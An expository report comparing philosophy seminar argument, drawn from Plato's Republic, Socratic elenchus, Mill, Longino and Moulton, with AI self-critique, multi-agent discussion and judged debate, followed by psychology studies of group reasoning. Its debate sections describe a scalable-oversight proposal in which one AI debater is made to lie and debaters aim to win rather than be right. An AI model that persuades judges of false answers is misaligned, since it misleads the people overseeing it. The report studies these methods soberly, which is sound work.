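# Philosophy seminars compared with AI debate and self-critique

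## How does a philosophy seminar work, and what are its AI counterparts?

A philosophy seminar is a meeting at which one person defends a thesis and the others look for flaws in it. The speaker gives a talk or circulates a paper, a chair takes questions, and the speaker answers them in turn. Since 2018, AI researchers have proposed similar procedures for language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may criticise its own draft and rewrite it. Several models may compare their answers to a question, or two may argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers hope each procedure will catch mistakes that would remain in a single answer.

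Philosophy talks end with questions, as talks in other subjects do, but the questions often matter more than the lecture. *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), describes this discussion, which can last an hour. Questioners offer counterexamples, allege fallacies and point out ambiguities, and each exchange goes back and forth several times. People raise a hand to ask a new question, or a finger to follow up on the current one. The chair keeps order but does not rule on who is right. The audience may leave without agreeing on who argued better, partly because the rules of argument are themselves open to dispute.

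The philosopher David Chalmers, in his *guidelines for respectful, constructive, and inclusive philosophical discussion*, asks participants to object to theses, not people, and to allow that an objection may have an answer. They don't need to keep pressing until the speaker gives in, and their questions may also strengthen the speaker's position. Philosophy, he writes, "isn't a zero-sum game". Real seminars often fall short of these norms. According to the IAI essay, bluster can silence careful reasoning, but discouraging sharp questions makes it easier for famous speakers to get away with bad arguments.

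The seminar follows a much older pattern, the *disputatio*. Van Loon and Sarzano (2020) describe it in *Presenting & debating*, a teaching text for the University of Zurich. Someone answers a question with a thesis, such as "there is no free will". The defender of the thesis then argues that prior causes determine all events and that whatever prior causes determine is not free, so the will is not free. An opponent objects to the argument, the defender replies, and so on.

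### One exchange in Plato's *Republic*

An exchange early in Book I of Plato's *Republic*, written about 380 BC, shows these moves. Socrates visits Cephalus, a rich old merchant, who remarks that the chief use of money is to spare a good man from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates draws a thesis from this remark, that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then describes a case in which a friend lends someone weapons while in his right mind, goes mad, and asks for them back. Cephalus agrees at once that returning them would not be just.

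An objection is any reason to think that a thesis is false or that the argument for it fails. The lent weapon is a counterexample, which is an objection that gives a case a definition or general claim classifies wrongly. If the definition is correct, returning the weapon is just. Returning it is not just, so the definition is not correct. Cephalus himself supplies the second premise when he agrees that the weapon should not be returned to a madman.

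Cephalus had other replies open to him, which Sean McAleer discusses in *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue. Cephalus could have insisted that it is just to return the weapon even to a madman, which philosophers call biting the bullet. McAleer finds this the less plausible course, since most people are surer of particular moral judgements than of general principles.

Another way to answer a counterexample is to draw a distinction, so that the definition no longer has the unwelcome consequence. Cephalus's son Polemarchus does something like this when he takes over the argument. He quotes the poet Simonides, for whom justice is giving each person his due. Socrates gets him to agree that the weapon is in a sense due to its owner, yet should not be returned while the owner is mad. Polemarchus answers that friends owe it to friends to do them good. If "due" means what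 is fitting for a person and not simply what belongs to him, the definition does not require anyone to arm a madman.

A defender can also revise the thesis. By this stage Polemarchus holds that justice is benefiting friends and harming enemies, and that a person's friends are those who seem good to him. Socrates points out that people misjudge one another, so on this view it would often be just to help the bad and injure the good. "Let us change our ground," says Polemarchus, and he redefines a friend as someone who both seems good and is good. Revising a thesis is similar to drawing a distinction, but a defender who revises admits that the earlier version was wrong instead of claiming to have meant the right thing all along.

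The remaining reply is to give up the thesis. Cephalus does so immediately ("You are right") and leaves to attend a sacrifice. Polemarchus gives his up after a longer argument, when Socrates has persuaded him that a just person harms nobody.

McAleer mentions that Cephalus could also have said that definitions in ethics hold only for the most part, as Aristotle thought moral truths do. A single odd case would then not refute a definition. This reply challenges the rule that one counterexample is enough, and the conversation in Plato contains no procedure for settling that dispute.

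### Sound arguments and persuasive ones

A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers also use "sound" more loosely, for arguments whose true premises support the conclusion well without strictly proving it. A persuasive argument leads its audience to accept the conclusion. Because persuasiveness depends partly on the audience, an argument can have either quality without the other.

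In Plato's *Republic*, before the discussion of true and false friends, Socrates leads Polemarchus through a chain of small questions. They agree that justice is a craft like medicine or navigation, that every craft has its own field, and that the field of justice is the safekeeping of things not in use. But whoever is best at guarding something is also best at stealing it, so the just man is a kind of thief. Polemarchus has agreed to every step and has no answer. He says that he no longer knows what he meant, though he still believes that justice is helping friends and harming enemies.

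McAleer argues that Polemarchus should have rejected the assumption that justice is a craft. A doctor can use medicine to heal or to poison, so a craft, unlike a virtue, is morally neutral. Paul Shorey, who translated the edition of Plato quoted here, says in a note that the fallacy is deliberate. If they are right, it was reasonable for Polemarchus to keep his definition even though he could not say what was wrong with the argument. Yet he later abandons the definition because of a different argument. A defender can lose an exchange to a bad argument even when his thesis should be rejected, so the result of an exchange is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning in it.

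### The same exchange between language models

The following examples apply the case of the weapon to each AI procedure to illustrate how it works. They do not report experiments. A language model has access only to what it learned in training and to the text that a program passes to it, so what each party "sees" depends on the text in its prompt. Researchers can also run several copies of one model side by side and give each a different text.

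In self-critique, the same model is both author and critic. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompt to get a draft from the model, a second to get feedback on the draft, and a third to get an improved version based on the earlier drafts and feedback. The feedback should be specific (identifying the words at fault) and actionable (proposing a change). The model repeats the feedback and revision steps until the feedback contains a stop signal or it reaches a fixed number of rounds, which was at most four in the paper's tests.

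Suppose the first draft is Cephalus's definition. The feedback might describe the mad friend and recommend an exception for harm, and the next draft might define justice as telling the truth and returning what one owes, unless returning it would do serious harm. The model can also abandon the definition altogether. But the loop has no step for showing that an objection is mistaken, because after the feedback the model either stops or writes a new draft.

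In *The Counterexample Game*, which opens with the same passage of Plato, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) divided the work between separate copies of a model or between different models. One produced a counterexample to a definition, another repaired the definition, and the cycle started again. The repairing model was told not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. A clause like "unless payment would do serious damage" comes close to merely listing an exception. As in SELF-REFINE, the model that received a counterexample had to revise, so it could end up repairing a fault that didn't exist.

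Multi-agent discussion has no fixed critic. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model, usually three, answer a question separately. Each copy then received the others' answers and reasoning and was asked to update its own answer in light of them. Most tests had two of these update rounds, and the copies nearly always ended in agreement. Despite the word "debate" in the title, no copy had a side to defend.

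If three copies are asked what justice is, one might offer Cephalus's definition and the other two "giving each person his due". The first copy is free to concede, and the prompt practically encourages it to. None of the copies has Socrates' role, so the counterexample of the mad friend comes up only if one of them happens to mention it. If the first copy changes its answer, it may be because of a counterexample or because it was outnumbered, and the final answer can look the same either way.

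In judged debate, as the term is used here, two sides are assigned opposite answers, so there is always an objector, and conceding hurts a debater's chance of winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the one who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. In the original proposal the debaters choose their answers and may even choose the same one, but for their first experiment the researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar.

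Suppose the question is whether Cephalus's definition is correct. The debater for "no" raises the case of the mad friend. The debater for "yes" can reject the case, or reply that the debt still stands but isn't due until the friend recovers. The debater for "no" may then ask what happens if he never recovers. But the debater for "yes" cannot concede the point without losing, and it cannot change its position as Polemarchus does.

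In the debate scheme proposed by Irving and colleagues, a debater can't change its answer partway through. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. If the first then switches to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. They grant that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. But they care about the end of training, when both debaters should already be using the best arguments available, and a debater that could recommend Hawaii should have opened with it. Models revise their answers between debates instead, as training changes the answers they start with.

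| | Seminar dialectic | Self-critique | Multi-agent discussion | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A speaker and questioners, with a chair | One model, or copies of it, as author and critic | Several models, all in the same role | Two models on opposite sides |
| What each party sees | The whole discussion | The question and the draft; the reviser also has the earlier drafts and feedback | The question and the other models' answers | The question and every statement so far; the judge may lack facts that the debaters have |
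| May anyone concede? | Yes | Yes, by rewriting | Yes, by adopting another answer | Only by losing |
| Who decides | Nobody officially | The same model | The models, by converging | The judge |
| What counts as success | A thesis that survives or improves, with no agreed test | A higher score, or a draft that readers prefer | A final answer that matches the known one | For a debater, winning; for the researchers, a win for the true answer |

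The arrangement in *Elenchus* (2026) is closer to the seminar than any of these. A language model plays Socrates, and a person defends their own views. The model is instructed to look for tensions among the person's commitments and to strengthen the position by challenging it, rather than defeat the person. The person can concede or revise without penalty. Because a human defends the views, the system cannot provide evidence about whether models correct one another.

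### Why errors are hard to count

Ground truth is an accepted correct answer that researchers can check a reply against. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a school problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. Because the correct total is known, researchers can record each model's answer before and after an exchange and count how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

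"What is justice?" is a conceptual question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. Questions about free will and the nature of consciousness are standard examples. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, even if the answer is hard to find. Many subjects contain both sorts of question. For example, we can prove whether a set of voting rules is consistent, but whether those rules capture what anyone means by fairness is a conceptual question.

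Suppose a model starts with Cephalus's definition of justice and ends with Polemarchus's. The critic may have nothing to add and readers may prefer the new definition, but this doesn't show that it is closer to the truth, and in Plato's dialogue it fails too. Researchers could check whether the model's claims are consistent, which, as McAleer points out, is also what Socratic questioning tests. But Cephalus would be consistent if he decided that it is just to arm a madman. For tasks without an automatic measure, Madaan and colleagues had people or another model choose the version they preferred. Researchers could score definitions of justice the same way, but the scores would measure how well a text convinces its readers.

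Cooper and colleagues suggest that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, especially in context, which would partly solve the problem. Utilitarianism, for example, is roughly the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. One objection is that it gives no clear guidance when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If its defender has already limited the theory to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, whatever one thinks of utilitarianism. Cooper and colleagues admit that the general claim is hard to justify in theory, but they cite as evidence that opponents in unsettled debates often recognise the same arguments as important, and that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. Similarly, people who disagree about what justice is can agree that the case of the weapon counts against Cephalus's definition. Still, assessors who share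 a mistaken assumption will also agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with an answer key would be.

Most experiments on these procedures use questions with an answer key. Gains on such questions show that an exchange can correct mistakes of that kind, but not whether it can do so when the only check on an argument is another argument. After models have exchanged objections and replies about justice or free will, an answer may survive because the objections removed its errors, or because the critic, the other models or the judge found it convincing. The rest of this report is about whether these exchanges remove errors or only select convincing answers.

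## Which features of a seminar could catch errors?

An objection improves a thesis only if someone notices the mistake and someone acts on it. Some philosophers explain how this happens by looking at what a single objector can do to a single argument, while others ask what a whole community needs before criticism has any effect.

### What a refutation proves

Socrates' usual method in Plato's early dialogues is called *elenchus*, Greek for testing or refutation. *Socratic Method* (Benson, 2009) describes the steps. Socrates asks a question, often what some virtue is, and the other person answers with a thesis. Socrates asks more questions until the other person has agreed to several further statements, then shows that these statements together imply that the thesis is false.

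*Socratic Philosophizing* (2012), a survey of research on the Socratic method, gives an example from Plato's *Charmides*. Charmides claims that sound-mindedness is restraint, but he agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't. Those two premises rule out his definition, so he and Socrates reject it. But Socrates has shown only that the three statements cannot all be true, so Charmides could have kept the definition by denying either premise.

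Gregory Vlastos, a historian of ancient philosophy, called this "the problem of the elenchus" in a 1983 article. Socrates claims to have proved the thesis false, yet he has given no reason within the argument to accept the premises. Suppose a man is 90% confident of a thesis and of each of two premises, and regards the three as unrelated. When he learns that they can't all be true, his confidence in each should fall to about 63%. He has no more reason to reject the thesis than to reject either premise, and he should still think the thesis is more likely to be true than false. If he had been 99% confident of each premise, his confidence in the thesis should fall to about 15%.

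A refutation therefore counts strongly against a thesis only if the premises were more credible than the thesis to begin with. Benson argues that Socrates can't claim his premises are more credible, because he requires only that the other person believe them, and that person also believes the thesis.

Vlastos thought Socrates relied on an unstated assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. If someone defended such a belief by dropping a premise of Socrates' argument, they would always have another belief that Socrates could use against it. Vlastos also thought Socrates took his own moral beliefs to be consistent because they had held up in many discussions. If both assumptions are right, Socrates has no false moral beliefs, so any premise he accepts himself is true.

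Richard Kraut replied that there was no problem to solve, because every argument has undefended premises and can still prove its conclusion if they are true and compelling. He also found it incredible that Socrates expected to have a new argument ready every time someone went back and changed a premise. Vlastos then conceded that only one of the early dialogues, the *Gorgias*, contains evidence for the first assumption.

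Kraut's answer makes a refutation only as reliable as the premises that both sides find obvious, and people can find the same false thing obvious, though he is right that a discussion has to start somewhere. Vlastos's assumption would give a stronger result, since removing contradictions would then tend to remove falsehoods. But Socrates could support it only with his experience of past arguments, which had the same weakness. Without some such assumption, making our beliefs consistent may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it, as Davidson points out in *Plato's Philosopher*, because we might throw out the true belief and keep the false one.

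Socrates also insisted on sincere answers. Davidson recalls a passage in which the sophist Protagoras offers to grant a point for the sake of argument and Socrates angrily refuses. A contradiction gives people no reason to change their minds if they don't believe the statements that conflict. But even sincere speakers may not change their minds. Benson counts 21 characters whose claims to wisdom Socrates examines, and only seven of them come to accept that they are ignorant. Others revise the thesis or propose a new one, and some leave. These are characters in Plato's writing, so the count isn't evidence of how often real people concede, but it suggests that Plato didn't expect a contradiction to be enough to make someone concede.

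### The prover and the sceptic

An argument can fail because a premise is false or because the conclusion doesn't follow. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher of logic, has developed an account of how dialogue exposes the second fault. She treats a deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, as a conversation between two characters. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of her book *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Prover wants to establish the conclusion and Skeptic wants to block it.

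The sceptic first grants the premises. The prover then moves towards the conclusion in small steps, and at each step the sceptic may ask why it follows or describe a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. The sceptic will stop at the first gap, so the prover has a reason to leave none. In *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice* (Dutilh Novaes, 2020), real mathematicians fill the two roles. A mathematician working alone has to imagine the sceptic, which is why the philosopher French, in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, calls Dutilh Novaes's view the "built-in opponent" conception.

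Polemarchus needed a sceptic when Socrates argued that the just man is a kind of thief. The premises Polemarchus had granted imply only that the just man would be good at stealing, not that he steals, just as a doctor who knows about poisons need not be a poisoner. A sceptic could have stopped the argument there without having a view about what justice is.

The two characters have opposite goals, but French calls their exchange only semi-adversarial. *Deductive dialogues are Prover-Skeptic games, after Dutilh Novaes*, by bnnyng, a reader of the book, contrasts the sceptic with a refuter, who is trying to disprove the argument. A refuter loses if the argument is good, but a sceptic loses nothing by being convinced and so has no motive to keep inventing difficulties. The opponent in a judged debate is in the refuter's position, since it can win only if the other side's answer fails.

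This kind of checking helps little with many of the best-known disputes in philosophy. For example, a sceptic may find no gap in the earlier argument that the will is not free because prior causes determine all events. Philosophers who believe in free will usually reject one of the premises, but the sceptic has agreed to grant them.

### Objectors who believe what they say

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that someone who can't answer the reasons against his opinion has no good ground for preferring it. Mill thinks he should hear those reasons from people who believe them, defend them in earnest, and make the best case they can, and that hearing them only from his own teachers, in their words and with their replies, isn't enough.

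Mill argues that only people who believe the opposing view will present it in its most plausible form, so that the listener feels its full difficulty. Belief might also matter because people who hold a view have usually met the standard replies to it and know why they found them unconvincing, so they can keep arguing after the first answer. A teacher going through the objections to his own position is likely to stop at the reply that satisfied him.

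Where an important truth has no real opponents, Mill thought we should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find. Stevens and Cohen (2021), in *Angelic devil's advocates and the forms of adversariality*, are more positive about devil's advocates. They describe a devil's advocate as a cooperative arguer who plays the opponent for the sake of the argument, and they say this opposition can help an argument achieve its purpose.

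A debater that must defend an assigned answer is a devil's advocate. Sincerity may not matter much when an objection is already familiar, since anyone can press it, but it matters more when nobody has thought of the objection yet. A colleague who shares the speaker's assumptions can argue the other side energetically and still attack only the points they both already doubt.

### Longino's four conditions

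Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, asks what a community must be like for criticism to work. She starts from the view that data support a theory only together with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption seldom notice they are making it. Someone who doesn't share it is more likely to ask about it. *The Deep Sociality of Science*, an article in the magazine Science for the People, concludes that a community with varied assumptions is more likely to be objective.

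Longino adds four conditions, which Rolin (2021) lists in their later wording. The first is publicly recognised venues for criticism, which in philosophy include the discussion after a talk and journals that print replies. The second is uptake, where members respond to criticism and it affects what they believe over time. A department that thanks its critics but teaches the same course every year does not meet this condition.

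The third condition is shared standards. A critic has to appeal to something the other side also accepts as a reason, such as consistency or a body of evidence. People can criticise the standards too, but only by holding other standards fixed. The last condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. A view should not prevail because its supporters have more power, and the community has a duty to include dissenters. In 1990 Longino called this condition simply "equality". The later word "tempered" fits her view that people with different training or records don't deserve the same authority on every subject.

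Freedman (2009) objects in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* that Longino's account reduces objectivity to agreement about standards that belong to a particular context. If so, a community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. Scientists can run experiments, which may produce results that nobody in the community expected. Much less can upset an agreement on a conceptual question, so Freedman's objection is more serious for philosophy than for the sciences Longino was writing about.

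### Moulton's criticism of the adversary method

Most of these accounts assume that opposition is useful. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, first published in 1983, Janice Moulton (2003) questions the belief that the best or only way to evaluate a philosophical claim is to subject it to the strongest possible opposition. She accepts this method as one among several but objects to treating it as the standard for all philosophical work.

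Moulton argues that debate works best when people disagree about one isolated claim. But claims usually belong to a system of ideas. A critic who rejects the whole system has to attack its claims one at a time while provisionally accepting most of the others. Even if the critic wins, the defender can patch the argument or find another one for the same conclusion. Moulton suggests that it may be more effective to set the counterexamples aside and show that other premises and data support a different system.

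She also thinks the adversary method is too easy on vague claims. A philosopher can offer a few examples and promise that a full theory will follow. Counterexamples then don't count against the claim, because the philosopher treats each as a detail to sort out later. A rival who has worked out the details gives critics more to attack and may fare worse as a result.

Moulton's main example is an argument she admires. In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson grants her opponents' claim that a fetus is a person. She asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless the reader stays connected for nine months. Most readers think they would have the right to disconnect themselves. So even if a fetus is a person, it doesn't follow that abortion is wrong.

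Moulton accepts that this defeats the opponents' inference, but she doubts it is a good way to reach a conclusion about abortion. The story has to leave out things such as how the pregnancy came about, what life the child would have, and what the woman owes to other people. Someone making the decision has to consider how these things affect one another, and a story that included them all might just be another case of pregnancy. Counterexamples can eliminate a principle, but they can't show which one to adopt. *Whatever became of the socratic elenchus?* finds a similar limit in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where the elenchus can refute theses but, on its reading, cannot produce viable ones by itself.

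One response to such criticism is to separate opposition from hostility. In 1999 Trudy Govier distinguished the minimal opposition she found in every argument from "ancillary" adversariality, which covers rudeness and aggression. On this view, a seminar can drop the aggression and keep the objections. Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, admits flaws in her defence of the claim that all arguments contain minimal opposition. Either way, the distinction does not answer Moulton's point about systems, because a polite questioner can still take claims one at a time.

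*Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* defends rivalry itself. Two invented characters, Sonia and Charles, argue about politics. When they both want to win, they argue for an hour and work through many objections, until Charles has no arguments left and stops believing that the Conservatives have the best platform. In the friendly version, they test fewer objections. The example makes it plausible that wanting to win can make people put in effort that goodwill would not. But it assumes that running out of arguments is a good reason for Charles to change his mind. Moulton denies this, because people can often blame a public defeat on a poor performance, and sometimes they are right.

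*Adversarialism in Philosophy*, a post on the blog In Due Course, compares philosophers with surgeons. The surgeons its author knows will condemn a terrible study in the hallway but never tell the speaker what they think. An objection that never reaches the speaker can't lead to a correction, so this is a good argument for asking hard questions in public. It doesn't show that hard questions are enough to decide between two systems of ideas, which was Moulton's main doubt.

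### Five features and the errors they leave

These accounts suggest that a good seminar has five features: critics with different beliefs, freedom to concede, shared standards for arguments, a record that outlasts the meeting, and an audience able to assess the replies. The arguments for these features concern what each could do in principle, and experiments on human groups provide separate evidence.

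Critics with different beliefs could find false premises that the speaker takes for granted. A sceptic who grants those premises will miss these errors. How much the critics differ matters more than how many there are. Ten people with the same training may all overlook the same assumption, and copies of one language model are an extreme case of this. But as Moulton points out, people who disagree about everything can't hold a debate, so any one meeting has to leave some premises unexamined.

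Freedom to concede helps speakers correct errors they have already seen but have a motive to defend. Chalmers's guidelines leave room for it by not treating discussion as a contest. In practice, conceding can still hurt a speaker's reputation. *Adversarial Argument Might Not Serve Philosophical Debate*, ArtsJournal's excerpt of an Aeon essay, observes that people risk more of their reputation by proposing an idea than by criticising one. Freedom to concede also lets a speaker give up a true thesis because of a bad objection. Speakers therefore also need to be able to keep a thesis for a while without having an answer to the objection, as Polemarchus did after the argument about thieves.

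People who share standards for judging arguments can agree that a step doesn't follow, that a word has changed its meaning or that two claims conflict, even when they disagree about the conclusion. Shared standards can do little about a false premise that everyone accepts. A mistaken standard is worse, because it affects every argument judged by it. For example, if definitions in ethics hold only for the most part, a seminar that lets a single counterexample refute a definition will keep rejecting good definitions.

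Some objections take longer to find than a meeting lasts. A written record lets people return to an argument later and notice if the speaker's last answer contradicts the first. It also allows the slower comparison of whole systems that Moulton wants. But a record preserves mistakes as well as corrections, and it helps only if somebody reads it critically.

An audience could catch a speaker who answers a different question from the one asked, or who sounds confident without answering. Mill thought that open discussion often hardens the views of people on each side and helps the calmer bystander most. But the bystander has to understand the subject well enough to see when a reply misses the objection. Listeners who know much less than the speaker may have only the speaker's manner to judge by, and those who share the speaker's assumptions will find a reply convincing for the same reason the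 speaker does.

An error that everyone in the room shares can go uncaught even in a meeting with all five features. In the *Republic*, nobody objects when Socrates treats justice as a craft, so the conversation continues as if the point were settled. McAleer could object more than two thousand years later because Plato had written the argument down and McAleer, unlike Polemarchus, did not accept the premise.

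## How well does objection and reply work among people?

Psychologists have tested whether discussion corrects errors, mostly using puzzles with known answers so that they can check whether people who changed their minds were right to do so. Some of this work tests a theory from *Why do humans reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They propose that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments other people offer.

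On this theory, people are lenient with their own reasons and demanding with other people's. Someone making a case looks for whatever supports it and can stop at the first passable reason, because a listener will object if it isn't good enough. The listener has to be more careful, since a bad argument could leave them with a false belief. A person reasoning alone has nobody to object. According to *Why Do Humans Reason?*, someone who privately rehearses the defence of an opinion may hold on to a mistake or choose what is easy to justify over what is best. If the theory is right, people should catch more errors by disagreeing with one another than by thinking harder on their own.

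### The selection task

The best-known puzzle in this research is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They often pick E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule and no letter on the back of the 4 could. The task requires working out where a counterexample might be, and only about 10% of people solve it alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*.

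Moshman and Geil, in *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), had people discuss the task in small groups. Between 70% and 80% of the groups solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Some groups probably found an answer that none of their members had at the start, because too few groups would have included someone who already knew it to explain the whole gain. If 10% of people can solve the task alone, about 41% of groups of five will include at least one of them, and if 20% can, about 67% will.

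Later studies found smaller but still large gains, such as a rise from 20% to 63% in a study by Mercier and colleagues. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much from these as from ordinary group work. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and to feedback from the payoffs. It seems people can sometimes learn from others without anyone trying to persuade them, at least when they can tell from the money they win or lose whether they are right, which is feedback philosophers don't get.

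### Arguments or confidence?

A group might reach the right answer because someone gave a good argument, or because people who are right tend to sound sure of themselves. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents.

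After each answer, the student read an argument that an earlier participant had given. The researchers chose arguments without phrases like "it's obvious", and because the arguments were printed, they carried no tone of voice. Students with a wrong answer changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. When students had the right answer and read an argument for a wrong one, they didn't change their minds in any of 35 cases.

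The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that we can't tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument, and 62 of those could then explain the solution. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle gave up the right answer. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were as likely to change their minds as people who were less sure.

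The researchers also checked whether people were only reacting to the wording. They changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked. It misled only one of the 26 people who had the right answer.

In Neuchâtel, Switzerland, 98 students tried the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Of the groups that Trouche and colleagues analysed, 11 had at least one member who had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In four of those 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Three other groups reached the right answer even though every member had started with a wrong one.

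One printed argument convinced fewer than half of the people who needed it, whereas conversation convinced all of those 11 groups. Trouche and colleagues suggest this is because people in a conversation can rephrase their arguments and answer objections. The comparison is loose because the participants and settings differed, but it is some of the best evidence that replies add something to a good argument.

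One group rejected the right answer even though a member had found it. They argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since it isn't clear where widowers or people in civil unions belong. The researchers could not decide how to score this, so they left the group out of the analysis. A philosopher would say the students had drawn a distinction, and other people in a seminar would have to decide without an answer key whether it was a good one.

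### When wrong answers spread

In other experiments, confidence mattered more. In 1997 Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right chose that person's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that this can happen because the only person with the right answer sometimes never mentions it if they aren't very sure of it.

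Trouche and colleagues found a similar difficulty among 151 French schoolchildren, aged about ten. In one problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He has made €20, but it is tempting to say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like losing money. Only eight of the 13 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 for two other problems. The researchers think that the children who were right could do the sum but couldn't explain why €10 was wrong. Polemarchus likewise couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument that the just man is a thief.

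Discussion can also move a group further from the truth, even when everyone responds sensibly to the arguments. In a 1993 study, Levin and Druyan gave children a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, and more of them had the wrong answer after discussing it than before. Trouche and colleagues doubt that confidence was the cause. The children hadn't learned the distinction, so given what they knew, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better.

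Laughlin and Ellis (1986) argued that for a group member with the correct answer to prevail, that member must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise it. A more basic requirement is a system of rules within which someone can show that an answer is correct, and conceptual questions lack one. Stanovich and West (1999) found something similar with probability problems whose correct answer experts had long disputed. Ordinary people found arguments for the standard answer no more convincing than arguments against it.

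The success of groups also gives only limited support to Mercier and Sperber's theory, because a rival theory predicts it too. On the rival theory, reasoning evolved to improve people's knowledge, but in a way that works best when they share the labour of finding arguments and checking for errors. Other critics accept that reasoning began as argument but think that people later came to use it for reflection and important decisions. If so, solitary reasoning might be better than Mercier and Sperber's theory implies. Moshman himself, in a review of this research, concludes that groups can be either more or less rational than their members, depending on the group's size and circumstances and on whether people respect reasons and one another.

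Discussion may also push people apart or make a group more extreme. If most members already lean the same way and each looks for reasons to support that view, everyone will hear many arguments for it and few against. In a related study in 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper found that people judged evidence in light of what they already believed, and that opposing sides could move further apart after considering it.

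Accepting a good objection can also move people further apart without any bias on their part. Suppose Anna is 90% confident that we should always do whatever saves the most lives, and 60% confident that it is wrong to push a man to his death to save five others. Ben is 60% confident of the first claim and 90% confident of the second. Both treat the claims as unrelated until someone points out that they can't both be true. If Anna and Ben adjust their confidence consistently, hers falls to 78% and 13%, and his to 13% and 78%. They started 30 percentage points apart on each claim and are now 65 points apart.

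### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared people who disagree sincerely with people who do so because they were asked to. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), an extract adapted from her book, describes one such experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people also favoured a low amount. In one version a third person agreed. In the others this person argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote all the arguments in advance and gave the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate the same ones. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated her own ideas from those she had taken from others.

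Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, say that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, groups either knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real opinion. They found that sincere dissenters improved the quantity and quality of the group's solutions more than any of these devil's advocates did.

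In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says even a dissenter who is wrong can free people from a unanimous majority.

Mill wanted objections from people who believed them because he thought they would make a better case. The compensation experiment can't test that, since both kinds of dissenter used the same words. It suggests a different advantage of sincerity, that listeners think harder about an objection when they believe the speaker means it. Role-players might lose that advantage however good their arguments are. But Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of people's ideas, and someone can have many good ideas about a question and still answer it wrongly.

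### Do philosophers judge cases more reliably?

Philosophers might do better than students, since they have years of practice with arguments. They often test a principle by judging an imaginary case, as Socrates did with the borrowed weapon. If small changes in presentation alter those judgements, such changes can also affect whether a counterexample succeeds.

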